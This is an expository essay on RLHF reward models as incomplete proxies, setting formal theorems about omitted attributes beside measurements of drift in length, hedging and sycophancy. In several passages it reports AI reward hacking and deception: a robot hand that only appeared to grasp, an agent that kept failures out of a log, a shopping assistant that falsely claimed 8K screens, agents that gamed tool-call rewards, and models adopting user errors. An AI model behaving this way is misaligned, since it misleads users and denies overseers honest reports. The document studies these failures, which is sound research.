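# Theorems about proxies that omit attributes, compared with measured drift in response length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy

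## How a reward model comes to stand in for what people want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people rate highly. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called a reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a single score. The language model is then trained to score well. The score is a proxy, an objective that training optimizes in place of what people want from an answer. Theorists have asked what happens when a proxy counts only some of the attributes people care about, where an attribute is any property of an outcome, such as its accuracy, its length or the time it takes to read. Experimenters, mostly working separately, have measured how RLHF changes language models' response length, formatting, hedging and readiness to agree with the user. Whether the theorems explain these measurements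 depends on what the score leaves out, and a score can leave out an attribute in more than one sense.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) prints answers that a small language model gave before and after this training. One question was why adults do not roll off the bed. Before training, the model answered in one 29-word sentence that adults have developed the muscle memory to keep still in their sleep. After training, its answer was seven sentences and about 175 words long. It begins with nearly the same explanation, then adds that moving about in one's sleep is uncomfortable, that a fall could hurt, that some people simply choose to stay in one position, and that certain medical conditions cause movement at night, for which medication might help. It concludes that staying in bed is mostly a matter of "choice and comfort", which is hard to reconcile with its opening explanation.

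Longer answers are not always worse. Asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the same researchers' model picked paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent a paragraph on the other options. But the extra 146 words added very little to the bed answer, which raises the question of why training would favour it.

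### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good example answers. This model, called the base policy, defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual reasons for going further than imitation: ideal answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. People find it much easier to choose between two answers.

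Liu and colleagues take a pair of replies from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. The user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other replied that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, then noted that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The user preferred the second reply, which is more accurate but also sixteen times as long and far more hedged, and the data don't record why.

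To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(y) for the score of response y to a given prompt. The model assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the padded bed answer scores 1.5 and the short one 0.7. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the padded answer is 69%. Equal scores would give 50%.

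Training reverses this calculation. Developers start with the raters' choices and infer the scores by adjusting the reward model's parameters until those choices are as probable as possible under the formula. If raters saw many pairs like this one and picked the padded version 69 times in 100, the best-fitting difference in scores would be ln(0.69/0.31), which is 0.8 again. If they picked it 90 times in 100, the difference would be about 2.2. The fit uses only how often raters picked each answer, so raters who found the longer answer more informative have the same effect on the score as raters who skimmed both and picked the one that looked thorough.

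Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to score three public sets of comparisons. In Arena Human Preference, a set of chatbot conversations, the responses people had chosen averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In HH-RLHF, an older set of much shorter dialogues, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. Only the gap within a set carries meaning, so the negative average doesn't mean the chosen HH-RLHF responses are bad. The HH-RLHF gap is 4.18, and for a single pair that far apart the formula gives the higher-scoring response a 98.5% chance of winning.

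### From a score to a trained model

With the reward model fixed, the language model can train against it. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process can go wrong quickly, since the score is a fit to a limited set of comparisons and may be badly off for text unlike anything in that set. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the language model π trains to maximize, for each prompt,

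E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here E[r(y)] is the average score of the responses that π produces. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the base policy. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π_base(y) over the responses π produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero if π has not moved. The constant β is the optimization pressure. A larger β means a smaller penalty for moving away from the base policy in pursuit of reward. Other researchers write the penalty with a coefficient equal to 1/β. Singhal and colleagues, for example, used a coefficient of 0.04 in their standard runs and 0.12 in stricter ones, so β was 25 and about 8. These values mean little on their own, because doubling every score difference has the same effect as doubling β.

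This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response the probability

π(y) = π_base(y) · e^(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula reweights the base policy toward high scores. Return to the bed question and pretend that only two answers exist, with the base policy writing the short one 80% of the time and the padded one 20%. At β = 1 the padded answer's share rises to 36%. At β = 3 it is 73%, and the policy has moved 0.66 nats from where it began. At β = 5 it is 93%. The raters' preference never changed from 69 to 31 in all this. Real training only approximates the formula, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) or one of its relatives, but the formula is what most of the theory about RLHF works with.

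Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same score and needs no further training. It draws N responses to each prompt from the base policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. N replaces β as the setting that controls how strongly the score affects the output. In the two-answer example, the padded response wins whenever it appears at least once in the N samples, so its share is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. Researchers like best-of-N because only the score determines which samples are kept, so a quirk of the training algorithm cannot cause any systematic difference between the selected responses and the base policy's.

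RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Chang and colleagues describe an eight-stage recipe that trains the model on mathematics and programming, using rewards from automatic checks, before it uses any learned reward. RLHF comes last and covers the open-ended quality of answers, for which no automatic check exists. They put it there partly because a learned reward is easier to game, and they note that "a higher pointwise score does not always correspond to a better response." Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

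### What "omitted" can mean

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the best-known theorem about incomplete objectives, which is that under certain conditions, optimizing a proxy that counts only some attributes drives the uncounted ones to their minimum. The proxy in their model takes only a short list of attributes as input, so it cannot respond to any others.

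A reward model has no explicit list of attributes. Developers typically build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The new layer computes that number from an internal summary of the whole prompt and response. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the size Singhal and colleagues used, the summary consists of 4,096 values. In principle, the score can respond to anything in the text, including its length, bullet points, hedges, flattery and false statements. It is therefore unclear at first how a theorem about objectives that ignore attributes could apply to a model that pads its answers. People who say that RLHF "omits" something may be describing any of three different situations.

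Strictly, an attribute is omitted if people care about it and the proxy does not change with it when everything else stays the same. Chang and colleagues report a clear case from a different stage of their recipe, where the language model learns to answer questions by searching the web. A judge model compares the final answer with the known correct one, and the reward can be positive only if at least two tool calls succeeded. The reward does not depend on whether the answer uses what those calls returned. A model that can answer without searching can therefore get the full reward by running two searches and ignoring the results. Chang and colleagues know about this gap and audit the model's runs for it, but their reward does not correct it.

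When people say a reward model omits an attribute, though, they often mean that the raters could not observe it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give examples in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. In another, people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes an agent that runs commands on a user's computer while the evaluator sees only a log file. A policy that keeps its failures out of the log gets higher ratings than its performance warrants.

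Consequences that arrive after the conversation are hidden in the same way. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop in which an assistant could see a table of product features but the customer could not. The customer asked questions, decided what to buy and rated the assistant on the spot. As the assistant trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose, but the value of the purchases fell until it was negative. Liang and colleagues scored that value by whether the product met the customer's requirement and at what price. One trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the options had one, when none did. The customers and raters were language models, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect among human shoppers.

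The reward in that shop depended partly on what the assistant claimed about the screens. Customers like hearing that a product has the right feature, whether or not it does, so the claim can raise the score. When raters cannot see an attribute, they judge by visible signs that seem to go with it, and those signs enter the reward. This differs from strict omission, in which the omitted attribute has no effect on the score.

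An attribute can also be misweighted, meaning that the score includes it with the wrong weight or the wrong sign. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used "misweighting" for proxies that contain the same desiderata as the true objective but differ on their relative importance. Their example is a traffic controller that should keep both commuting time and acceleration low, but whose reward penalizes acceleration too little. They have two other categories, for proxies that measure the wrong quantity and proxies that measure the right one over too narrow a range. Their categories do not match the ones here exactly. They class a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as measuring the wrong quantity, while under the strict definition above it omits an attribute.

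For preference data, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the response is, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Suppose α = 0.8, the short bed answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0.1, and the padded one has q = 0.7 and s = 1. The short answer then scores 0.74 and the padded answer 0.76. The worse answer scores higher even though the reward omits nothing and gives true quality four fifths of the weight.

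More than one of these descriptions can apply to the same case. If raters cannot check a fact and instead judge the answer by how confident it sounds, they cannot see its accuracy, and they give confidence weight it should not have. The neutral term "exploited feature" is therefore useful for any measurable feature of responses that training increases or decreases because the change raises the reward.

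Telling the situations apart takes evidence about what the raters could see and evidence about the score. The bed answers show why the second kind is harder to get. They differ in both length and what they assert, so a difference in their scores would not reveal which of these the reward model had responded to. The reward gap, the mean score of responses that have a feature minus the mean score of those that lack it, has the same problem, because responses with the feature tend to differ in other ways too. A cleaner test uses a counterfactual pair, two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The reward counts that feature if the two scores differ and omits it if they don't. When the scores differ, the size and direction of the difference must still be compared with what people want. Length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy each need this test separately,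 because the way a reward model is built does not determine in advance which of them it counts.

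## The theorem that optimizing an incomplete objective drives the uncounted attributes to their minimum

Economists studied strict omission decades before anyone trained a reward model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why home remodeling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and disruptive. In their model, a contractor divides attention between timely completion, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care over detail, which the homeowner cannot. An hour of work is equally burdensome to the contractor whichever task it goes to. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner prefers. Once any part of the fee depends on the finishing date, however small, only hours spent on timeliness raise the contractor's pay, so every hour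 goes to timeliness. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner, and they conclude that the best contract has no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind a public controversy over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. That fear makes sense if encouraging them competes with teaching basic skills for the same hours. But if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding test scores becomes stronger.

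The computer scientist Stuart Russell later made a similar point about machines, remarking that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this into a theorem.

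### The model and its first theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value b_i, and every state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises in every attribute. This constraint represents a shared resource, such as time, money or attention. Raising any attribute uses some of it, and lowering any attribute releases some.

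The person gives a machine, called the robot, a proxy Ũ that takes only J of the L attributes as input, with J smaller than L. The proxy is continuous and increases with each of those J attributes. The robot then changes the state step by step, along any route that stays within the limits and makes the proxy approach its highest possible value.

**Theorem 1.** If the state converges to some point s\*, then s\*_k = b_k for every uncounted attribute k.

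The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction. Suppose that an uncounted attribute k ended above its minimum. Lower it by a small amount ε that keeps it above b_k. Since C rises in every attribute, this releases some of the resource and C is now strictly below zero. Since C is continuous, there is room to raise some counted attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state is

s′ = s\* − ε·e_k + δ·e_j,

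where e_i stands for one unit of attribute i and nothing of the others. Lowering k left the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k. Raising j increased it. So s′ is a possible state with a higher proxy value than s\*, which cannot happen if the robot ended where the proxy is highest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts or videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so U is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, and they represent this by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

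The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest with revenue and engagement quality at √50 ≈ 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1. Whether this is a loss depends on where the system started. Suppose it started with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a total of 16. If the system raises the first pair together and lowers the second pair together just enough to stay within the budget, the total rises to 20, falls back to 16 when the pairs have swapped values, and ends at 14.1.

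Total utility rises and then falls because the trade-off between revenue and diversity changes. At the start, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh of that amount. When revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, the same increase reduces diversity by seven times that amount. The proxy omits diversity, so the robot keeps increasing revenue.

However, the example fits the theorem only if no attribute can go below zero, because a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Moving well-being from 0 to −1 would use more of the resource instead of releasing some. If well-being could fall to −100, the proxy's optimum would still leave it at 0, and the conclusion of Theorem 1 would be false.

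### When reaching the minimum does harm

Theorem 1 doesn't establish that anyone is worse off. Neth gives a case with two attributes, x and y, in which utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. Maximizing the proxy drives x to its minimum, which is what the person should want, because each unit of the resource adds twice as much utility when it goes to y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u be compact, disregarding the lower bounds for the moment. This means that the set includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, continuing to change the state in one direction must eventually either exhaust the resource or lower utility below u. The case with x + 2y fails this condition because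 x can fall and y can rise forever while utility stays at 4 and the resource is never exceeded.

**Theorem 2.** Compactness holds if and only if, for every utility level u, every proxy of the kind described and every uncounted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower whenever b_k is below B.

One half of the proof reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. If the lower bound leaves room to lower k from that state, the robot can raise the proxy further by lowering k and spending the released resource on a counted attribute. The highest proxy value overall therefore lies outside this set of states, and a robot that gets close enough to it must leave the set. The other half takes a case where Compactness fails and constructs a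 proxy that the robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to u or above.

In any one world with fixed lower bounds, utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum. The paper's abstract describes utility as becoming "arbitrarily low", but Theorem 2 concerns what happens as the lower bound on an uncounted attribute is set lower and lower. B depends on u, so the worse the outcome, the lower the bound must be.

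Neth uses a small example to show how much depends on this. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with utility x + y. The constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

and neither attribute can go below 0. Unlike the sum of squares, this constraint rises in both attributes everywhere, and Compactness holds. The best state has x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. A robot that maximizes x alone pushes y to 0 and x to log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, so utility ends at 4.25. Someone who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, is worse off. Someone who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, is slightly better off. If beauty could fall to −1, x could rise only to about 4.29 and utility would end at 3.29, which is worse than either start. With a bound of −10 it would end at −5.68.

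So Compactness can hold while optimizing an incomplete proxy leaves people better off than before, which makes the condition too weak to explain why proxies fail. Neth argues that it is also too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a floor. Suppose utility can never fall below 0. Then every state has a utility of at least 0, and the set that Compactness concerns, for u = 0, is every state with C(s) ≤ 0. That set extends forever, because lowering an attribute never violates the constraint. To show that this exclusion is arbitrary, he applies the sigmoid function used in the Bradley-Terry model to x + y. Utility now lies between 0 and 1, but the ranking of states is the same. The robot ends in the same corner, and the same states are better than that corner, but the theorem no longer applies. This is a problem for applying Theorem 2 to chatbots, because a single bad answer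 can presumably do only limited harm.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state where utility is highest, at least one uncounted attribute is above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximizing the proxy never gives the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some uncounted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example with happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) and fails for a start at (2, 2), as it should. It depends only on how the states rank, so it doesn't matter whether utility has a floor.

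He also defines two measures of the loss from optimizing the proxy. The ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus the utility of the state reached by optimizing the proxy, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. This is the most utility anyone should give up to learn the true utility function and maximize it directly. The actual proxy loss uses the starting state instead of the best state, and is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

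Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the minimum would be worse than the present, the theorem only has to show that optimization reaches the minimum. For RLHF, this seems the right split between what is assumed and what must be shown. Hardly anyone would dispute that answers with the lowest possible accuracy are worse than those of the base policy, but it is an open question whether training pushes accuracy anywhere near that point.

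Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, avoid assuming unbounded utility in a different way. In their model the true reward of any outcome lies between −1 and 1, and the proxy can depend on anything. They derive a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for a highly capable optimizer to stay above a safety threshold. The bound multiplies two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the second grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about, because the designer must then specify many acceptable alternatives. They argue that the bound is impractically large for complex tasks, but they also prove that weak enough optimization of a suitable proxy can beat doing nothing.

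The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the value of one group still gives no information about the value of another. Reward models are useful because what raters prefer in one answer helps predict what they prefer in others, so it is hard to know how much of the bound applies to reward models.

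### Two remedies

Within their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can avoid the loss by holding the uncounted attributes fixed. The designer defines the proxy as true utility with those attributes frozen at their starting values, and forbids the robot to change them. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility, but the gain may be zero. In the recommender that starts with diversity and well-being at 7, those two attributes take up 98 of the 100 units of the budget. The other 2 units are already split in the best possible way between revenue and engagement quality, so the robot cannot increase utility.

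Neth objects that designers omit attributes mainly because they cannot measure them, and an attribute that nobody can measure is difficult to hold constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is a serious obstacle in practice.

In their other remedy, the person checks the state at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. Between checks, a robot could ruin an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, so the safest policy against the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The positive result assumes an efficient robot, one that lowers an uncounted attribute only as far as it must to raise a counted one.

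It also needs a way to choose what to count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

which is roughly the utility that one more unit of the resource would produce if it went to that attribute. They prove that if the proxy counts the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, then every small, efficient improvement in the proxy is also an improvement in utility. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was a good one to begin with. By the time all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves slowly enough for the person to intervene in time.

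The two remedies also work together. If the proxy always counts the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. This requires U to be concave and C to be convex, as in the recommender.

The difficulty is that the person must be able to measure every attribute that may at some point enter the proxy, and must know how much each contributes to true utility. Neth points out that someone who knew all this would have little need for a proxy. The proofs also rely on Compactness, so they don't cover utilities with a floor. Neth suggests a less ambitious procedure he calls "chill optimization," in which the person optimizes the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stops and looks for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but he concedes that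 even that can be missing, because the harm may arrive late or have some other cause. The procedure also can't guarantee any improvement, since utility may start to fall immediately.

### Applying the assumptions to language models

Applying Theorem 1 to RLHF means treating the state as the attributes of a model's typical responses. The theorem assumes that people always want more of each attribute, but nobody wants the longest possible answer, or the shortest. Length would therefore have to be represented by separate attributes, such as the information an answer contains and the reader's time it saves.

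The theorem also requires strict omission. Even a small weight can move the optimum away from the minimum. If the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two attributes, its optimum would put them at 0.70 instead of 0. At half the weight, it would put them at 3.16, and total utility would be 19 out of a possible 20. A reward model is unlikely to strictly omit anything visible in the text.

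It is more plausible for things that raters could not check. The theorem can also cover rewards that depend on a visible stand-in, because its proof, as Neth observes, requires the proxy to increase with the counted attributes but does not require true utility to do so. For example, if people care about accuracy but the reward depends on confidence and not on accuracy, accuracy still falls to its minimum when the two compete for the same resource.

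It is less clear whether attributes of a response compete in this way. When a user is wrong, a model can't both agree and be accurate. Checking a claim takes effort that could go into making the answer look thorough. But writing a wrong date instead of the right one saves no words and frees nothing else that could be used to raise the reward.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows why this matters. For any two responses to the same prompt, it gives

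π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_base(y₁)/π_base(y₂)] · e^(β(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 for every β. Suppose the base policy writes an answer with the right date three times as often as the same answer with a wrong date, and the reward model scores them equally. The trained model will also write the right date three times as often, however strong the optimization pressure. An omitted attribute declines only if responses with less of it tend to have more of something that the reward counts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the shared resource guarantees this at the optimum. For language models, it has to be established case by case, and responses with more of the omitted attribute can also have more of what the reward counts, as with the teacher whose two kinds of teaching help each other. If accurate answers tend to be clear and detailed, which raters like,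 training can improve accuracy even though the reward doesn't count it.

An experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) fits this analysis. The reward models gave an answer about the same score whether or not it adopted a mistake the user had suggested, and the trained models' tendency to adopt such mistakes stayed within 0.09 of its starting level. One reward model gave higher scores to answers that invented details about things that don't exist, and the models trained against it invented such details in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%.

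The theorem describes the end of an optimization process, not how fast an attribute approaches its minimum. RLHF stops long before that point, and the KL penalty keeps the model near a base policy that already gives many accurate answers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to allow for something similar. Its AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among dimensions of quality. The agent acts as if each dimension the evaluation covers had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the dimension's weight in the evaluation, w is the weight people give it, and λ is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. A dimension the evaluation misses has only the weight (1 − λ)w.

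Wang and Huang prove that a dimension the evaluation does not cover gets less effort than it should, but not necessarily none. For example, if two dimensions are equally important and quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal split of effort is even. If the evaluation covers only one of them, at the correct weight, the other gets 20% of the effort when λ = 0.5 and about 1% when λ = 0.9. The result approaches the minimum of Theorem 1 only as λ approaches 1. Wang and Huang do not use this result to explain long or sycophantic answers, which they attribute to dimensions that the evaluation covers but weights too heavily.

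## Theorems in which the feature is counted at the wrong weight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers the end of optimization and an attribute that the proxy ignores completely. To predict how RLHF changes a language model, we need a result that also covers moderate optimization pressure and features that the reward may count. Shapira and colleagues prove such a result for any bounded numerical feature g of a response, like its word count or whether it agrees with the user (1 if it does, 0 if not).

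### The covariance theorem

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by e^(βr)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's responses. The trained policy's average of g is therefore

E_π[g] = E_base[g · e^(βr)] / Z.

Subtracting the base policy's own average gives

E_π[g] − E_base[g] = (E_base[g · e^(βr)] − E_base[g] · E_base[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

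The last step is just the definition of covariance. The feature increases if responses with more of it tend to have a larger e^(βr), and it decreases if they tend to have a smaller one. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is approximately

β · Cov_base(g, r).

For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share p of the base policy's responses, this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap. If the base policy almost always or almost never produces the feature, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so even a large gap has little effect at first.

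In the two-answer version of the bed question, the base policy writes the padded answer 20% of the time, the reward gap is 0.8, and the padded answer is 146 words longer. The covariance between length and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 146, or about 18.7 words. At β = 0.1, the approximation predicts that average length increases by 1.9 words, which matches the exact increase. At β = 1, it predicts 18.7 words, while the exact increase is 23.

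The approximation gets worse because the covariance changes during training. Shapira and colleagues show that the slope of E_π[g] at any β is the covariance between g and r under the policy trained at that β. The covariance under the base policy gives only the initial slope. If g is the reward, the slope is the reward's variance, which is never negative, so average reward never falls as β grows, whatever happens to other features.

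These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, so predicting a change over many prompts requires averaging the covariances within each prompt. Pooling responses to different prompts can produce a misleading correlation. If harder questions tend to get longer answers and also higher scores, length and score will correlate in the pooled data even if length makes no difference to the score of any answer. Training can't use that correlation to raise scores, because it doesn't change which questions the model gets.

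Best-of-N has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the base policy scores no higher than y. A response wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and it could be any of the N samples. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by N · U(y)^(N−1), and the change in the average of g is

N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)),

assuming no two responses tie. Only the ranking of responses matters here, so doubling every score changes nothing.

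### How far a feature drifts

The formula becomes especially simple if g and r follow a joint normal distribution under the base policy, with standard deviations σ_g and σ_r and correlation ρ. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(βr) raises the mean of r by βσ_r² and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then (βσ_r)²/2. The approximation for small β is exact at every β in this case, and the covariance is ρσ_gσ_r, so

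shift in g = βρσ_gσ_r = ρσ_g · √(2 · KL).

Suppose that response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), that length and reward have a correlation of 0.72, and that training moves the policy by 2 nats. Average length then rises by 0.72 × 50 × 2 = 72 tokens. Rewarding length alone would have raised it by 100 tokens, the most that any policy could achieve with 2 nats. Training on the actual reward produces a fraction of this maximum equal to the correlation.

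The drift grows with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the drift to 144 tokens would take 8 nats. Best-of-N gives similar numbers. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 adds about 64 tokens. Its divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, for which the RLHF formula gives 69 tokens.

Real response lengths are skewed and cannot be negative, so these figures are only a guide to magnitude. The normal case is also misleading at high pressure. In that case the correlation between g and r is the same at every β, so a feature that starts to rise can never start to fall.

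### Features that the reward ignores

If a feature is statistically independent of the reward under the base policy, both covariances are zero, and neither RLHF nor best-of-N changes the feature's average at any β or N. Knowing that the reward omits a feature is therefore not enough to predict drift.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the covariance theorem that holds for any training step. When a step multiplies each response's probability by a factor ω, the average of g changes by Cov(ω, g). This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. They compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959, in which silver foxes bred for tameness alone also had spotted coats and floppy ears within a few generations.

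Their first test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of earning a reward, and some responses also had a trait that the reward ignored. The researchers kept the reward the same in every run but varied the correlation between the trait and quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

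The second test used a small language model and arithmetic questions with four options. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so agreement with the suggestion was strictly omitted. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Soubki and colleagues then gave the models wrong suggestions and measured whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the 10% and 25% runs, the suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it would not have earned extra reward.

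This result also shows a limit of the exact RLHF solution, which treats every prompt separately. On the test questions the suggestion was always wrong, so following it would never have earned a reward, and solving for each of those prompts separately would predict less agreement. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and this one learned a habit of agreeing, which was rewarded on average in training. The Price equation still matched the final change to within 0.033, because it uses the measured changes in the model's probabilities instead of predicting them from the reward. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a method of accounting, which cannot forecast a training run by itself.

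In a third test, they chose 15 internal features of another model by how strongly each correlated with correct answers before training. Over 20 training steps on mathematics problems, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Features with almost no correlation stayed near their starting levels, though some moved temporarily. In this test, the initial correlation with reward did predict the direction of drift. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another such framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

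### How a shared resource changes the covariance

The covariance theorem is compatible with Theorem 1, which says that uncounted attributes end at their minimum, because the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model compete for a limited resource. Suppose a model can spend at most 10 units of effort on an answer, divided between presentation and checking facts, and the reward counts only presentation. Among answers that use the whole budget, every unit spent on presentation is taken from checking, so the covariance between checking and reward is minus the variance of the reward, which is as negative as it can be.

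But the base policy also writes answers that do not use the whole budget. Suppose half its answers are hasty, with 2 units on presentation and 2 on checking. Another 49% are careful, with 5 on each, and 1% are showy, with all 10 on presentation. Careful answers have more of both than hasty ones, so checking and reward have a correlation of 0.80 under the base policy. Weak optimization therefore increases checking, from an average of 3.45 units to a peak of 3.88 near β = 0.35. By then the choice is mostly between careful and showy answers, and the covariance between checking and reward under the trained policy turns negative. Average checking falls to 1.25 units at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 2.

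Shapira and colleagues construct a similar reversal for a yes-or-no feature. Responses with the feature have the higher average reward, but a few responses without it have very high rewards and eventually dominate. The reversal can require a large N, as in the best-of-N version of the effort example. With N = 16, a showy answer is among the samples only 15% of the time, and average checking rises to 4.26 units. With N = 256, average checking falls to 0.38 units.

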